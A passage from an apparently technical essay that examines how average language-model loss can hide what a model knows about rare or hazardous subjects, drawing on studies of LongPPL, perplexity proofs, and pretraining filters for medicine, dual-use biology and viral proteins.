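The same constraint would apply to a hazardous subject. In the earlier sample of 10 million tokens, with ten relevant ones, a gain of 4.5 nats on each stood out, but a gain of 0.5 nats might not. A developer tracking gradual learning would need many more relevant tokens, either from specialist documents or from a far larger sample of general text.

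### Later uses of LongPPL

In their paper on hybrid architectures, Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to compare designs that combine full attention, which covers all the preceding text, with components that use fewer computing resources. Some of these components process only nearby text, and others compress the earlier text. The designs' average loss curves almost coincided, but their LongPPL differed greatly early in training. These differences shrank as training continued.

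However, they measured the two quantities on different text. The average loss came from web documents with a median length of 269 tokens, which contain hardly any distant text to remember. The comparison therefore shows what happens when the evaluation text doesn't test an ability, rather than dilution within one text. Evaluating on such text is still a realistic mistake, since short web documents are common in evaluation texts.

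Removing explicit position information from the full-attention layers left average loss on web documents nearly unchanged but lowered LongPPL substantially. In a model with 0.22 billion parameters, the RULER score rose from 35.3 to 44.8. A developer who checked only average loss would have missed the improvement.

In the October paper, Qiao and colleagues used LongPPL to forecast the effect of additional training on long documents. They trained 109 combinations of model size and training text, fitted a formula for the logarithm of LongPPL to the results from the four smaller model sizes, and predicted the results for the largest with an average error of 1.7%. Loss on selected tokens can thus follow a smooth and predictable curve, much as the overall average does.

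They then trained a model with 1.22 billion parameters on nearly 100 billion tokens of this kind and tested it repeatedly. As LongPPL fell, the overall RULER score rose, but the improvement was uneven. The score on one multi-query subtask rose from 18.75 to 45.00, while scores on the hardest retrieval subtask and a variable-tracking subtask stayed near the bottom of the scale. LongPPL is still an average over many kinds of dependence on distant text, so it doesn't show which kinds a model has learned.

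Loss on the selected tokens and average loss sometimes move together. In *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze the non-attention layers of hybrid models early in training to give the attention layers a head start. This improved LongPPL, ordinary training loss and scores on retrieval tests.

LongPPL selects tokens that depend on distant text, and there is no reason to expect success on a short reasoning problem to depend mainly on those tokens. Tokens selected for one ability may therefore be a poor guide to another.

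### A proof that a failure can vanish in the average

Fang and colleagues considered whether perplexity fails because the logarithmic measure itself is flawed or because the average includes too many tokens that don't matter. They argued for the second explanation, and their results are good evidence for it because LongPPL uses the same logarithmic loss and changes only which tokens it averages.

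In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) accept that averaging is a problem and prove an extreme case of it, but they argue that the logarithmic measure is a problem too.

The proof concerns a model that has to copy a string of zeros and ones. It makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, and represents token positions in a way that meets a mathematical condition called compactness. Most common methods do.
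- At each step, the model outputs whichever bit it considers more probable.
- The model never gives a bit a probability below some tiny fixed minimum, so the loss on a single bit can't be infinite.
- There is an infinitely long string of which the model can copy the first N bits correctly for every N, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.

The next step is to flip one of the first N bits. By an earlier theorem, such transformers make almost identical predictions for two inputs of equal length that end with the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions. One flipped bit is a small enough fraction when N is large enough, so the model still outputs the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong.

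That mistake adds a limited amount to the total loss, so its effect on the average shrinks toward zero as N grows. The average loss, which Veličković and colleagues call log-perplexity, therefore approaches its value for the string that the model copies correctly. If γ is 0, meaning the model is completely certain of every bit of the original string, the average loss on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero.

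Suppose the model gives 99.9% to each bit of the original string. On the changed string, it gives 99.9% to the wrong value of the flipped bit and 0.1% to the right one, for a loss of 6.91 nats on that bit. The average loss is 0.070 nats over 100 bits, 0.0017 over 10,000, and 0.0010 over a million. It can't go below 0.0010 because the model is also slightly unsure of every other bit.

In the weighted sum from earlier, the flipped bit is a group with a share of 1/N. The proof also shows that any model that meets the assumptions must have such a failure, however good it is otherwise. It doesn't show that these failures are common, and copying is an unusually strict task because a single wrong bit counts as failure. The proof defines loss slightly differently from usual, since the model predicts each bit after its own earlier outputs rather than after the correct ones.

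Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer they had trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings got longer, the average losses on the two converged, but the probability of copying the second string correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted the end of the line or of its turn too early.

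### The argument about confidence

The second argument would apply even to a single prediction. Veličković and colleagues imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right a fraction a of the time, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its average loss is

average loss = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

The table applies the formula to three invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Probability given to the chosen answer | Average loss, in nats |
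|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 90% | 60% | 0.551 |
| Moderate | 80% | 80% | 0.500 |
| Very confident | 90% | 99.9% | 0.692 |

The moderate model has the lowest loss, although it is the least accurate, because it is more confident than the hesitant model and less confident than the very confident one. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence has a loss of 6.91 nats, so a model that confident would have to be right 92.8% of the time to match the moderate model's loss.

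Extra confidence can therefore lower or raise loss, depending on how accurate and confident the model already is. Veličković and colleagues conclude that perplexity tends to favour less confident models, especially in long contexts.

One test for the effect used a transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits to determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On new strings of similar length, saved copies of the model with lower loss nearly always scored better, and the correlation between loss and score was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so copies with lower loss tended to do worse, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

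Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. A model that is 99.9% sure and wrong one time in ten is badly calibrated, and logarithmic loss is meant to penalise that. But someone who sees only the model's preferred answer is affected by whether that answer is right, and may never learn how confident the model was.

The two explanations are compatible. Veličković and colleagues say that almost none of their results about copying depend on the logarithm, and that LongPPL would not necessarily have the same problem because it averages over far fewer tokens. The confidence problem would remain, since LongPPL still uses logarithmic loss. It can't have mattered much in the comparisons by Fang and colleagues, because the correlations of −0.90 and −0.96 were already close to −1. It could matter more for text unlike the training data, such as the longer strings. A simple precaution is to report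 how often the model's most probable token is correct, alongside its loss on the selected tokens.

### Applying the rule to hazardous knowledge

The selection rule needs two predictions for each token, one made with the relevant information and one without it. For long documents, the information is the distant text. For a hazardous subject, the predictions could come from an unfiltered model and a filtered model, which is trained on data from which the developer has removed the subject. The gain would then be

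gain = ln P(token, from the unfiltered model) − ln P(token, from the filtered model)

This extension is an inference. The long-document experiments show that selection by contrast can work, but they don't test it on knowledge stored in a model's weights.

The sentence about beriberi shows what the rule might select if the two readers were the two models. "Thiamine" has a gain of 5.52 nats, and the reader who knows the disease gives it a probability of 0.50, so it passes both conditions. "Lack" has a gain of 1.79, just below the threshold, and "beriberi" has none. The rule would find the most important token without anyone labelling the text.

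False selections would be a greater problem when comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one than they are for long documents. LongPPL uses the same model to predict each token with and without part of the preceding text, so any difference comes from the missing text. A filtered and an unfiltered model come from separate training runs and would disagree on many tokens for unrelated reasons. If 0.5% of tokens passed the selection rule by chance, a text of 10 million tokens containing ten decisive ones would produce 50,000 false selections.

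Training three pairs of models with different seeds and keeping only the tokens that pass in every pair would reduce false selections. If the errors were independent, only about one false selection would remain. But they wouldn't be fully independent. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models with different seeds disagree most on infrequent tokens, so the same unstable tokens could pass in several pairs.

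The unfiltered model would also have to be competent in the subject. The second condition drops any token that this model can't predict, so a weak reference model would leave out the most advanced knowledge. A later, more capable model could learn that knowledge without any change in its loss on the selected tokens. Developers would have to repeat the selection as better reference models became available.

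Even a perfect contrast would find the tokens that depend on anything the filter removed, not just hazardous knowledge. A filter that discards whole documents on virology also removes harmless facts about vaccines and the history of medicine. Experts would therefore have to review at least a sample of the selected tokens, and the resulting list would be too sensitive to publish.

Once a list of tokens existed, using it would take little work. Qiao and colleagues selected their tokens once and stored the positions as character ranges, so they could score models with different tokenizers on the same passages. A developer could use such a list to score every copy of a model saved during training.

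But the developer would first have to check that the list measures the right thing. Fang and colleagues checked theirs by testing their rule on answers they already knew and by comparing LongPPL with benchmark scores across models. For a hazardous subject, the developer could run both checks with proxy questions such as those in WMDP. The rule should select the tokens that distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, and models with lower loss on tokens selected from ordinary documents should answer more of the questions correctly.

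## What happens to loss when a subject is removed from training

Two ready-made models usually differ in size, training text and much else, so a difference in their average loss has many possible causes. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one is a cleaner test of dilution, because the two differ mainly in what they could learn about the removed subject. Here, the gap is the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's loss on the same text. If dilution is the explanation, the gap should be clear on the subject and almost zero on other text, and the average loss should change by roughly the gap on the subject multiplied by the subject's share of the tokens.

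Missing knowledge of the subject explains only part of the gap in loss between the filtered and unfiltered models. Part also comes from chance differences between training runs, and part from unrelated things the unfiltered model learned from the removed text, such as how scientists write. Researchers therefore also have to measure loss on neighbouring subjects and on general text.

### Removing medicine from web pages

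Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They chose it because even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests after training on the ordinary version. Their definition of medicine roughly follows the content of medical exams, including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and neurology, but it leaves out public health, psychiatry and pregnancy. The filtered training data could therefore still include text about epidemics and depression.

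To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. One language model wrote a short description of each of the autoencoder's features, and another judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical features remained.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire training collection would have cost too much, so the researchers labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier combines a language model that reads forwards with one that reads backwards, because the words on both sides of a token help to show whether it is medical. On held-out web pages, it had an F1 score of 0.894, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that are flagged.

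Rathi and Radford compared three ways of using such labels:

- Document filtering discards every document that a separate classifier judges to be medical.
- Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the text, but the model gets no training in predicting them.
- Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

They then measured loss separately on medical articles from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and non-medical papers from arXiv and PhilPapers. They used the biology papers to check for unintended damage, since biology is the subject most likely to be affected when a filter removes medicine.

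In one experiment with 521-million-parameter models, researchers varied the strictness of the filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering had lower loss on biology than models trained with document filtering. Document filtering is wasteful because, by the autoencoder's labels, only about half the tokens in the documents it discards are medical.

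However, the medical loss may overstate how well the token filters work. Rathi and Radford used the same labelling method to remove unrelated tokens from the PubMed articles and to train the filter's classifier. Their medical loss is therefore measured on almost exactly the kind of token that token filtering withholds. They acknowledge that using loss as the measure favours loss masking in particular, which is one reason they also tested their largest models with questions.

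### Expressing the gap as lost compute

A gap in nats is hard to interpret on its own, so Rathi and Radford converted it into compute. They took the medical loss of a filtered model and read off the baseline curve how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The compute slowdown is

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

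For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. These slowdowns can therefore be converted to model sizes. A 30-fold slowdown means the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. For a 7,000-fold slowdown, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million.

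The largest model in the main series used only about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, which has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending the baseline curve to smaller models. The slowdown from token removal is clearly very large, but its exact size is less certain than the factor for document filtering.

The conversion also makes modest differences in loss look enormous. Rathi and Radford treat the baseline loss as proportional to compute to the power of −α, which gives

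slowdown = (filtered model's medical loss / unfiltered model's medical loss)^(1/α)

where both models used the same compute. As an invented example, let α be 0.05 and let the unfiltered model have a medical loss of 2.5 nats. A slowdown of 30 then corresponds to a filtered loss of 2.96 nats, and a slowdown of 7,000 to 3.89 nats. One slowdown is 233 times the other, but the gaps of 0.46 and 1.39 nats differ only by a factor of three.

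The effect on average loss over general text depends on the loss gap on medical text, in nats, and the share of tokens that are medical. It can't be calculated from the 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text alone.

### Answers to medical questions

Two multiple-choice tests drawn from medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE, measure the effect of filtering without using loss on running text. After some training in answering questions, the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model did better than guessing on both, while the filtered models scored around chance. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no visible effect in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

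Rathi and Radford also scored the models before this extra training, counting the possible answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The results were similar. This version of the test comes close to measuring loss on decisive tokens alone, because the question is fixed and only the answers differ.

The models also wrote longer answers to common health questions from a set called HealthSearchQA, and another language model judged the answers. According to the paper's text, models trained with token filtering were 10 times less correct and 4 times less coherent and relevant, but a figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for relevance and coherence. The drop is large either way, but neither set of figures should be treated as precise. The judge marked an answer as correct if its statements were true, even if it didn't answer the question.

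The gaps in knowledge are visible in the models' sample answers about how adults get botulism. The unfiltered model's answer described contaminated food and a bacterial toxin. The answer from the model trained with document filtering mentioned food poisoning but named the wrong bacteria. The answer from the model trained with loss masking was in fluent English but attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

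### Medicine is common in the training text

The token classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of the FineWeb-Edu documents, and in 37% of documents more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and half of the tokens in those were medical. If flagged documents are of average length, their medical tokens alone make up 9% of all tokens.

Medicine's 9% share of this collection is 90,000 times the share in the one-in-a-million example. With the invented gap of 1.39 nats, removing medicine would raise average loss on a held-out sample of the collection by at least 0.09 × 1.39, or 0.13 nats, and a developer would notice. The experiment confirms that loss on a subject can be separated from loss on other text, but it isn't an example of extreme dilution.

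Medical text is so common that a classifier missing one medical token in ten still leaves a great deal of it in a large collection. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Starting to filter 40% of the way through training reduced the slowdown by about a factor of ten. The gap between the two models therefore underestimates what medical text contributes, because the filtered model learned from some of it.

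### Removing dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues studied a subject much closer to hazardous knowledge, in larger models. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion of them in the main phase. To flag suspect documents, they used key terms taken from 24,453 documents about the biology that the WMDP questions cover.

The strict version of the filter discarded every suspect document in both phases of training. In the later phase only, the milder version added the second review, by a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples. The filtered models trained twice on part of the remaining text to replace what was removed, so all models trained on the same number of tokens.

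Both filters greatly reduced the models' scores on the WMDP biology questions, a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests complicate the measurement. The models could also still use information supplied in a document.

A broad test of general knowledge can show "no observed loss" even when a model has lost some knowledge, because the test averages over many subjects, just as average language-modelling loss does over many tokens. The filters removed plenty of harmless biology, and a model that knew less about the history of vaccination, for example, might lose only one or two questions in a thousand. The result is good evidence that filtering did no widespread damage, but weaker evidence that the models lost only dual-use biology.

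The filters removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase, but the share of hazard-relevant tokens could be much smaller. If the classifier had cleared nearly half of the suspect documents, as it did in the later phase, 4.46% of documents would have remained suspect. If one token in 200 in those documents were decisive, as assumed in the earlier example of virology papers, decisive tokens would make up roughly 0.022% of all tokens, or about one in 4,500.

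Even those tokens would mostly reflect ordinary virology and microbiology. If one in 100 of them concerned something dangerous, the share would be about one in 450,000. The ratios in the last two steps are invented, so the true share could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### Removing viruses from protein models

The most precise published losses come from protein language models, which are trained on proteins rather than ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and the model treats each amino acid as a token. It learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the ones on both sides. Assigning equal probability to all 20 would give a loss of 3.00 nats.

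Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins, which made up 0.88% of the sequences, from a collection of about 50 million. A broader filter also removed similar proteins from other organisms, bringing the total removed to 4.77%. The researchers trained models of five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. To compare the models, they hid one amino acid at a time in 5,161 held-out viral proteins and 3,000 non-viral ones.

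The table gives the gap on viral proteins. The last column shows the effect on a practical task, predicting how mutations change what a viral protein does. The effect is measured as the change in correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and the ranking found in laboratory experiments.

| Parameters | Gap in nats, viral proteins removed | Gap in nats, similar proteins removed too | Change in mutation ranking, viral proteins removed |
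|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.007 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.086 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.161 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.259 | −0.124 |

One table caption in the paper describes a positive difference in loss as better performance by the filtered model, but the text and graphs show that it means worse performance.

On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. At 3 billion parameters, the gap on viral proteins was at least 20 times that. Dilution requires this pattern of a clear effect on the subject and almost none elsewhere.

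The missing knowledge was also detectable in loss on viral proteins at a smaller model size than in the practical task, mutation ranking. At 150 million parameters, the loss gap of 0.074 nats was far too consistent across proteins to be sampling error, while the change of −0.019 in mutation ranking could easily have been chance. The drop in mutation ranking was statistically significant only in the two largest models. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so these tests don't account for variation between training runs.

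The gap grows much more slowly than the amount of data removed. The narrowest filter, which covered only proteins from viruses that infect humans, removed 0.11% of sequences and produced a gap of 0.102 nats at 650 million parameters. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences but produced a gap only 1.6 times as large. A small amount of training data can therefore account for most of what a model learns about a subject.

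### An average within the subject

The average over viral proteins has the same weakness as the average over general text. This table breaks down the 0.125-nat gap at 650 million parameters by type of virus. Each protein appears in only one group, so "other human-infecting viruses" doesn't include the pathogens in the rows below it.

| Group | Held-out proteins | Gap, in nats | Share of the total gap |
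|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses of bacteria, and unclassified viruses | 1,462 | 0.029 | 6.5% |
| Viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | 1,472 | 0.027 | 6.2% |
| Other human-infecting viruses | 1,461 | 0.361 | 81.6% |
| Pathogens of concern | 493 | 0.070 | 5.3% |
| Influenza A | 273 | 0.008 | 0.3% |

The pathogens of concern are human-infecting viruses on official biosecurity lists, so they are the group closest to hazardous knowledge. Their gap is only a little over half the viral average, and they account for about a twentieth of the total gap. The viral average mostly reflects one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. At 3 billion parameters, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total gap among families with at least 20 held-out proteins.

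This is partly because the unfiltered models predict retroviruses unusually well, so filtering can worsen their predictions more. If a model predicts influenza proteins poorly even after training on them, removing them from training will change its loss little. A small gap can therefore mean that the filter failed to remove the subject, that the filtered model learned it from the remaining data, or that the unfiltered model never learned it. The unfiltered model's loss helps distinguish these cases.

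### Dilution measured on real data

Maiwald and colleagues also scored the 650-million-parameter models on their full validation set of 253,870 sequences, of which 7,668 (3.02%) were viral. That is more than three times the viral share of the training data, because the researchers held out extra viral proteins for testing.

By the end of training, removing viral proteins had raised the loss on the viral part by 0.107 nats. On the non-viral part, the filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one, by 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If both groups contribute tokens in proportion to their number of sequences, the two terms of the weighted sum are

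- viral: 0.0302 × 0.107 = +0.0032 nats
- non-viral: 0.9698 × (−0.001 to −0.003) = −0.0010 to −0.0029 nats

Averaging over the whole set reduces the gap of 0.107 nats to 0.0032, and a tiny improvement on everything else cancels between 30% and 90% of that. The overall average therefore rises by only 0.0003 to 0.0023 nats. Someone who saw only the two averages could not tell that one model had never trained on virus data.

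With the broader filter, the gap was 0.147 nats on viral sequences and 0.002 nats on the rest. The average then rises by about 0.0064 nats, and the non-viral sequences contribute nearly a third of that increase. Both terms have the same sign here, but their sum would still give a misleading idea of where the loss increased.

The viral gap also widened throughout training. With the broader filter, it grew from 0.058 nats at step 25,000 to 0.147 nats at step 150,000. Over the last third of the run, the unfiltered model's viral loss fell by 0.037 nats, and the filtered model's fell by 0.010 even though it had no viral proteins to learn from.

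### Equal loss elsewhere, unequal skill

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld training on single skills to study how much a model learns about a subject from other text. They compared models at equal background loss, meaning equal loss on everything except the withheld tokens.

Most of Marosi and Antal's experiments used models that predict chess moves. The withheld skill was responding to check, which comes up on about 7% of boards. The moves players made in check stayed in the model's input, but training didn't reward it for predicting all of them. Marosi and Antal measured skill as the probability the model gave to legal escapes, divided by its total probability for legal escapes and moves that leave the king in check.

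In models with 9.7 million parameters, training on only 10% of these moves delayed the skill. To reach a score of 0.70, such a model had to lower its background loss 0.40 nats further than a model trained on all of them. Withholding the same proportion of randomly chosen moves caused no delay, so the delay came from the missing examples of this skill and not from training on fewer moves overall.

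Two models can therefore have the same background loss even though only one has the skill. This supports the dilution argument indirectly, because it shows that progress on other tokens doesn't determine how well a model predicts the tokens of interest. It isn't an example of dilution, because background loss excludes the withheld moves. At 7% of boards, those moves are common enough that an average including them would probably show the difference.

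Marosi and Antal describe the loss of skill with a formula. Let r be the fraction of the skill's examples that the model trains on, and let τ stand for how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. For a given chess position,

odds of a legal escape = odds in a fully trained model × (r + τ) / (1 + τ)

The odds here are the probability of a legal escape divided by the probability of an unsafe move. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, τ fell from about 0.155 to about 0.0145. A model trained without examples of the skill has r = 0, so its odds fell from 13% to 1.4% of a fully trained model's odds.

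Suppose the fully trained model's probability of a legal escape rises from 75% to 98%, so its odds rise from 3 to 49. The untrained model's odds then rise from 0.40 to 0.70, and its probability from 29% to 41%. It improves at a skill it was never trained on, but falls further behind the fully trained model. The same pattern would explain why Rathi and Radford found filtering more effective in larger models, and why the protein models diverged as training went on.

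The formula worked without adjustment for chess, and for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter language model. Marosi and Antal had to fit additional numbers for other skills, including those in the board game Othello and in chemical notation. The formula also does not give the value of τ for a hazardous subject. That value would depend on how much of the subject follows from ordinary science.

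The filtered chess models were more capable than their scores suggest. One with 64 million parameters put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king weren't in check. But when Marosi and Antal considered only legal replies, the model's most probable move matched the player's in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% by chance. It had learned which moves are good from the rest of the games and mainly lacked the rule about check. One missing piece of knowledge can therefore cause a large gap in loss in an otherwise capable model.

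The protein models relied more on direct examples. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, loss rose mainly on those families and changed little on the others. Training on one viral family apparently helps little in predicting the proteins of another, whereas general chess skill helps a lot in choosing a reply to check.

Researchers can also add a subject instead of removing one. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed a small share of specialist text into general training. After 200 billion tokens, models trained with and without the specialist text had similar losses on Dolma, a large general collection, even though those trained with it had lower loss on the specialist subject. In tests on music, chemistry and mathematics, models were then trained further on the specialist text. Those whose original training text was 2% specialist usually did several percentage points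 better than those whose original training included none.

### How far a mixed average would move

We can use the published loss gaps to estimate how much removing a subject from training would raise average loss if the subject made up a different share of the tokens. Rathi and Radford show their losses by subject only in graphs, so the table uses the two gaps for protein models with 3 billion parameters. The calculation treats predictions for everything else as unchanged.

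| Share of the subject in the evaluation data | Rise in average loss with a gap of 0.173 nats | Rise in average loss with a gap of 0.259 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0173 | 0.0259 |
| 1% | 0.00173 | 0.00259 |
| 0.1% | 0.000173 | 0.000259 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000173 | 0.0000259 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000017 | 0.00000026 |

Removing the subject from training would raise the average loss noticeably if the subject made up 10% of the evaluation data. At 1%, the rise would be smaller than 0.00267 nats, the standard deviation that Ajroldi and colleagues found between language models trained with different seeds. The rise would reach the threshold of 0.0076 nats calculated from that figure if the subject made up at least 4.4% of the data with the smaller gap, or 2.9% with the larger one. These percentages are only a guide, because protein models may vary more or less between runs.

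As the removed subject's share of the data shrinks, small changes in loss on the rest of the data can hide the gap even sooner. Maiwald and colleagues saw a change of at most about 0.008 nats on non-viral proteins. A change of that size in the opposite direction would outweigh a 0.173-nat gap at any share below about 4.4%. Eliminating sampling error and averaging over many seeds would not solve this problem, because filtering itself could slightly alter the model's other predictions.

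The gaps in the table are averages over every amino acid in a viral protein, including many that any protein model could predict. The gap on a decisive token of text could be much larger. But if such tokens made up one in 450,000, as in the rough calculation for dual-use biology, and the gap on each were 4.5 nats, 26 times the gap for viral proteins, average loss would rise by only 0.00001 nats.

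None of these studies measured loss on decisive hazardous tokens in ordinary text. Rathi and Radford measured it on medical tokens, which are harmless and common. O'Brien and colleagues used questions to measure proxy knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues measured whole proteins and point out that no benchmark yet connects a change in loss to biological risk. The size of the gap on hazardous tokens and their share of general text are therefore still estimates.

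O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, so researchers could already use them to run the token-by-token comparison proposed earlier, on general web pages that none of the models trained on. Using both the strictly and the mildly filtered models would provide a partial check, since both should show a loss gap from the unfiltered model on a token that reflects the missing biology. Even counting only tokens that reflect harmless proxy knowledge would replace the invented ratios above with measured ones.

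## When average loss still predicts hazardous knowledge

Average loss can predict what a model knows about a hazardous subject even when tokens on that subject contribute almost nothing to the average. If models trained on similar text pick up common and rare knowledge together, a model with a lower average loss will usually also know more about pathogens. This is the most serious objection to ignoring the average. Showing that hazard-relevant tokens contribute little to average loss doesn't answer it, because average loss and hazardous knowledge can still be correlated.

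### A fixed order of learning

The quantization model, which helps to explain dilution, also supports the objection. If a network learns pieces of knowledge in order of how often they help, average loss indicates how many it has learned. With the values used earlier, the network learns the piece that helps on one token in a million, about the 33,000th, when average loss is about 1.81 nats above its floor. A developer who knew the order could then infer from average loss that the network had learned that piece, even though learning it barely changed the average.

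Random variation between training runs hardly weakens that inference. Ajroldi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.00267 nats between runs, which at this stage corresponds to only about 600 of the 33,000 pieces. The developer's estimate of the network's position would therefore typically be off by about 2%.

The order of the list matters much more, and it depends on the training text. Suppose another developer adds enough virology papers to make the piece ten times as common in training. It moves up to about 4,000th place, and the network learns it when average loss on general text is still 2.16 nats above its floor. Anyone relying on the old list would expect the network to learn it only after the loss had fallen another 0.35 nats.

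### Test scores in one family of models

In real models trained on the same text, average loss is closely linked to test scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each of these three about every 43 billion tokens and compared each copy's training loss with its scores on 12 tests. The table gives the rank correlation between loss and score for five of the tests. A value of −1 would mean every fall in loss came with a higher score.

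| Test | What the model has to do | Rank correlation with training loss |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall facts from memory | −0.996 |
| HellaSwag | Choose how an everyday situation continues | −0.996 |
| GSM8K | Solve mathematical word problems | −0.975 |
| C-Eval | Answer exam questions in Chinese | −0.831 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | −0.804 |

Loss and scores both improve during training, so they would correlate strongly even if nothing else connected them. Models of different sizes also lay on the same curve, which is more informative. At a loss of about 2.00, for instance, models of two different sizes had indistinguishable TriviaQA scores. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and these largely shared the same curves as one another. Once the loss was known, a model's size and the amount of text it was trained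 on added little information about its scores.

TriviaQA is the most relevant of these tests, because few tokens of ordinary text depend on any one of its facts. The result suggests that the number of rare facts a model knows can rise in step with the fall in its average loss. But a TriviaQA score is an average over many unrelated facts, so it would hardly change if a model learned the usual number of facts but none of the few about toxins.

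The correlations for MMLU and C-Eval are weaker partly because scores on both stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which is also about where GSM8K scores began to rise. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct choice instead of counting right answers. An overseer can't apply the 2.2 figure to models with a different tokenizer or training text, as Du and colleagues warn.

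### General capability and WMDP scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, provide more direct evidence on hazardous knowledge, although they didn't use loss. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 general tests, including mathematics, common sense and medicine, and combined them into a single capability score, weighting the tests so that the score varied as much as possible between models. They compared this score with the models' results on the WMDP questions, the public proxy for hazardous knowledge. They also compared the WMDP results with training compute for the 21 models that had compute estimates.

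| WMDP subject | Rank correlation with capability score | Rank correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues report these correlations as negative because they count a lower WMDP score as safer. The table shows them as positive because more capable models answered more of the questions correctly.

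The models came from several developers, so the correlation holds across some variation in training text. But they ranged in size from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, and almost any two abilities will correlate over such a wide range. Some of the general tests also use WMDP's multiple-choice format, so a model that handles the format well would do better on both.

Even a correlation of 0.875 leaves many exceptions. If both scores followed bell curves, the more capable model would know less about hazardous biology in about 15% of pairs. Deliberate filtering can produce larger exceptions, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models.

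### The same average loss after different training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what determines the link between loss on general text and loss on test answers. They used over 6,000 saved copies of models and changed one part of the training setup at a time. For each setup, a curve of this form fitted the results well:

loss on test answers = K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

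E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that text could reach on the general text and on the answers. K and κ are fitted numbers that determine the shape of the curve.

If a change to the setup doesn't move the curve, models with the same general loss still have the same loss on the answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how far each change moved the curve as the area between the old and new curves. The area was 0.22 for changing the training text, 0.01 for changing the tokenizer, and 0.02 each for changing the architecture, model size, optimizer settings and context length.

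Two of their models illustrate this. Both use the Llama architecture with 417 million parameters and had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford filtered, and the other from C4, a general web collection. The first two rows of the table give losses on text, and the rest give losses on the correct answers to test questions.

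| Measure | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five text collections | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| FineWeb-Edu text only | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
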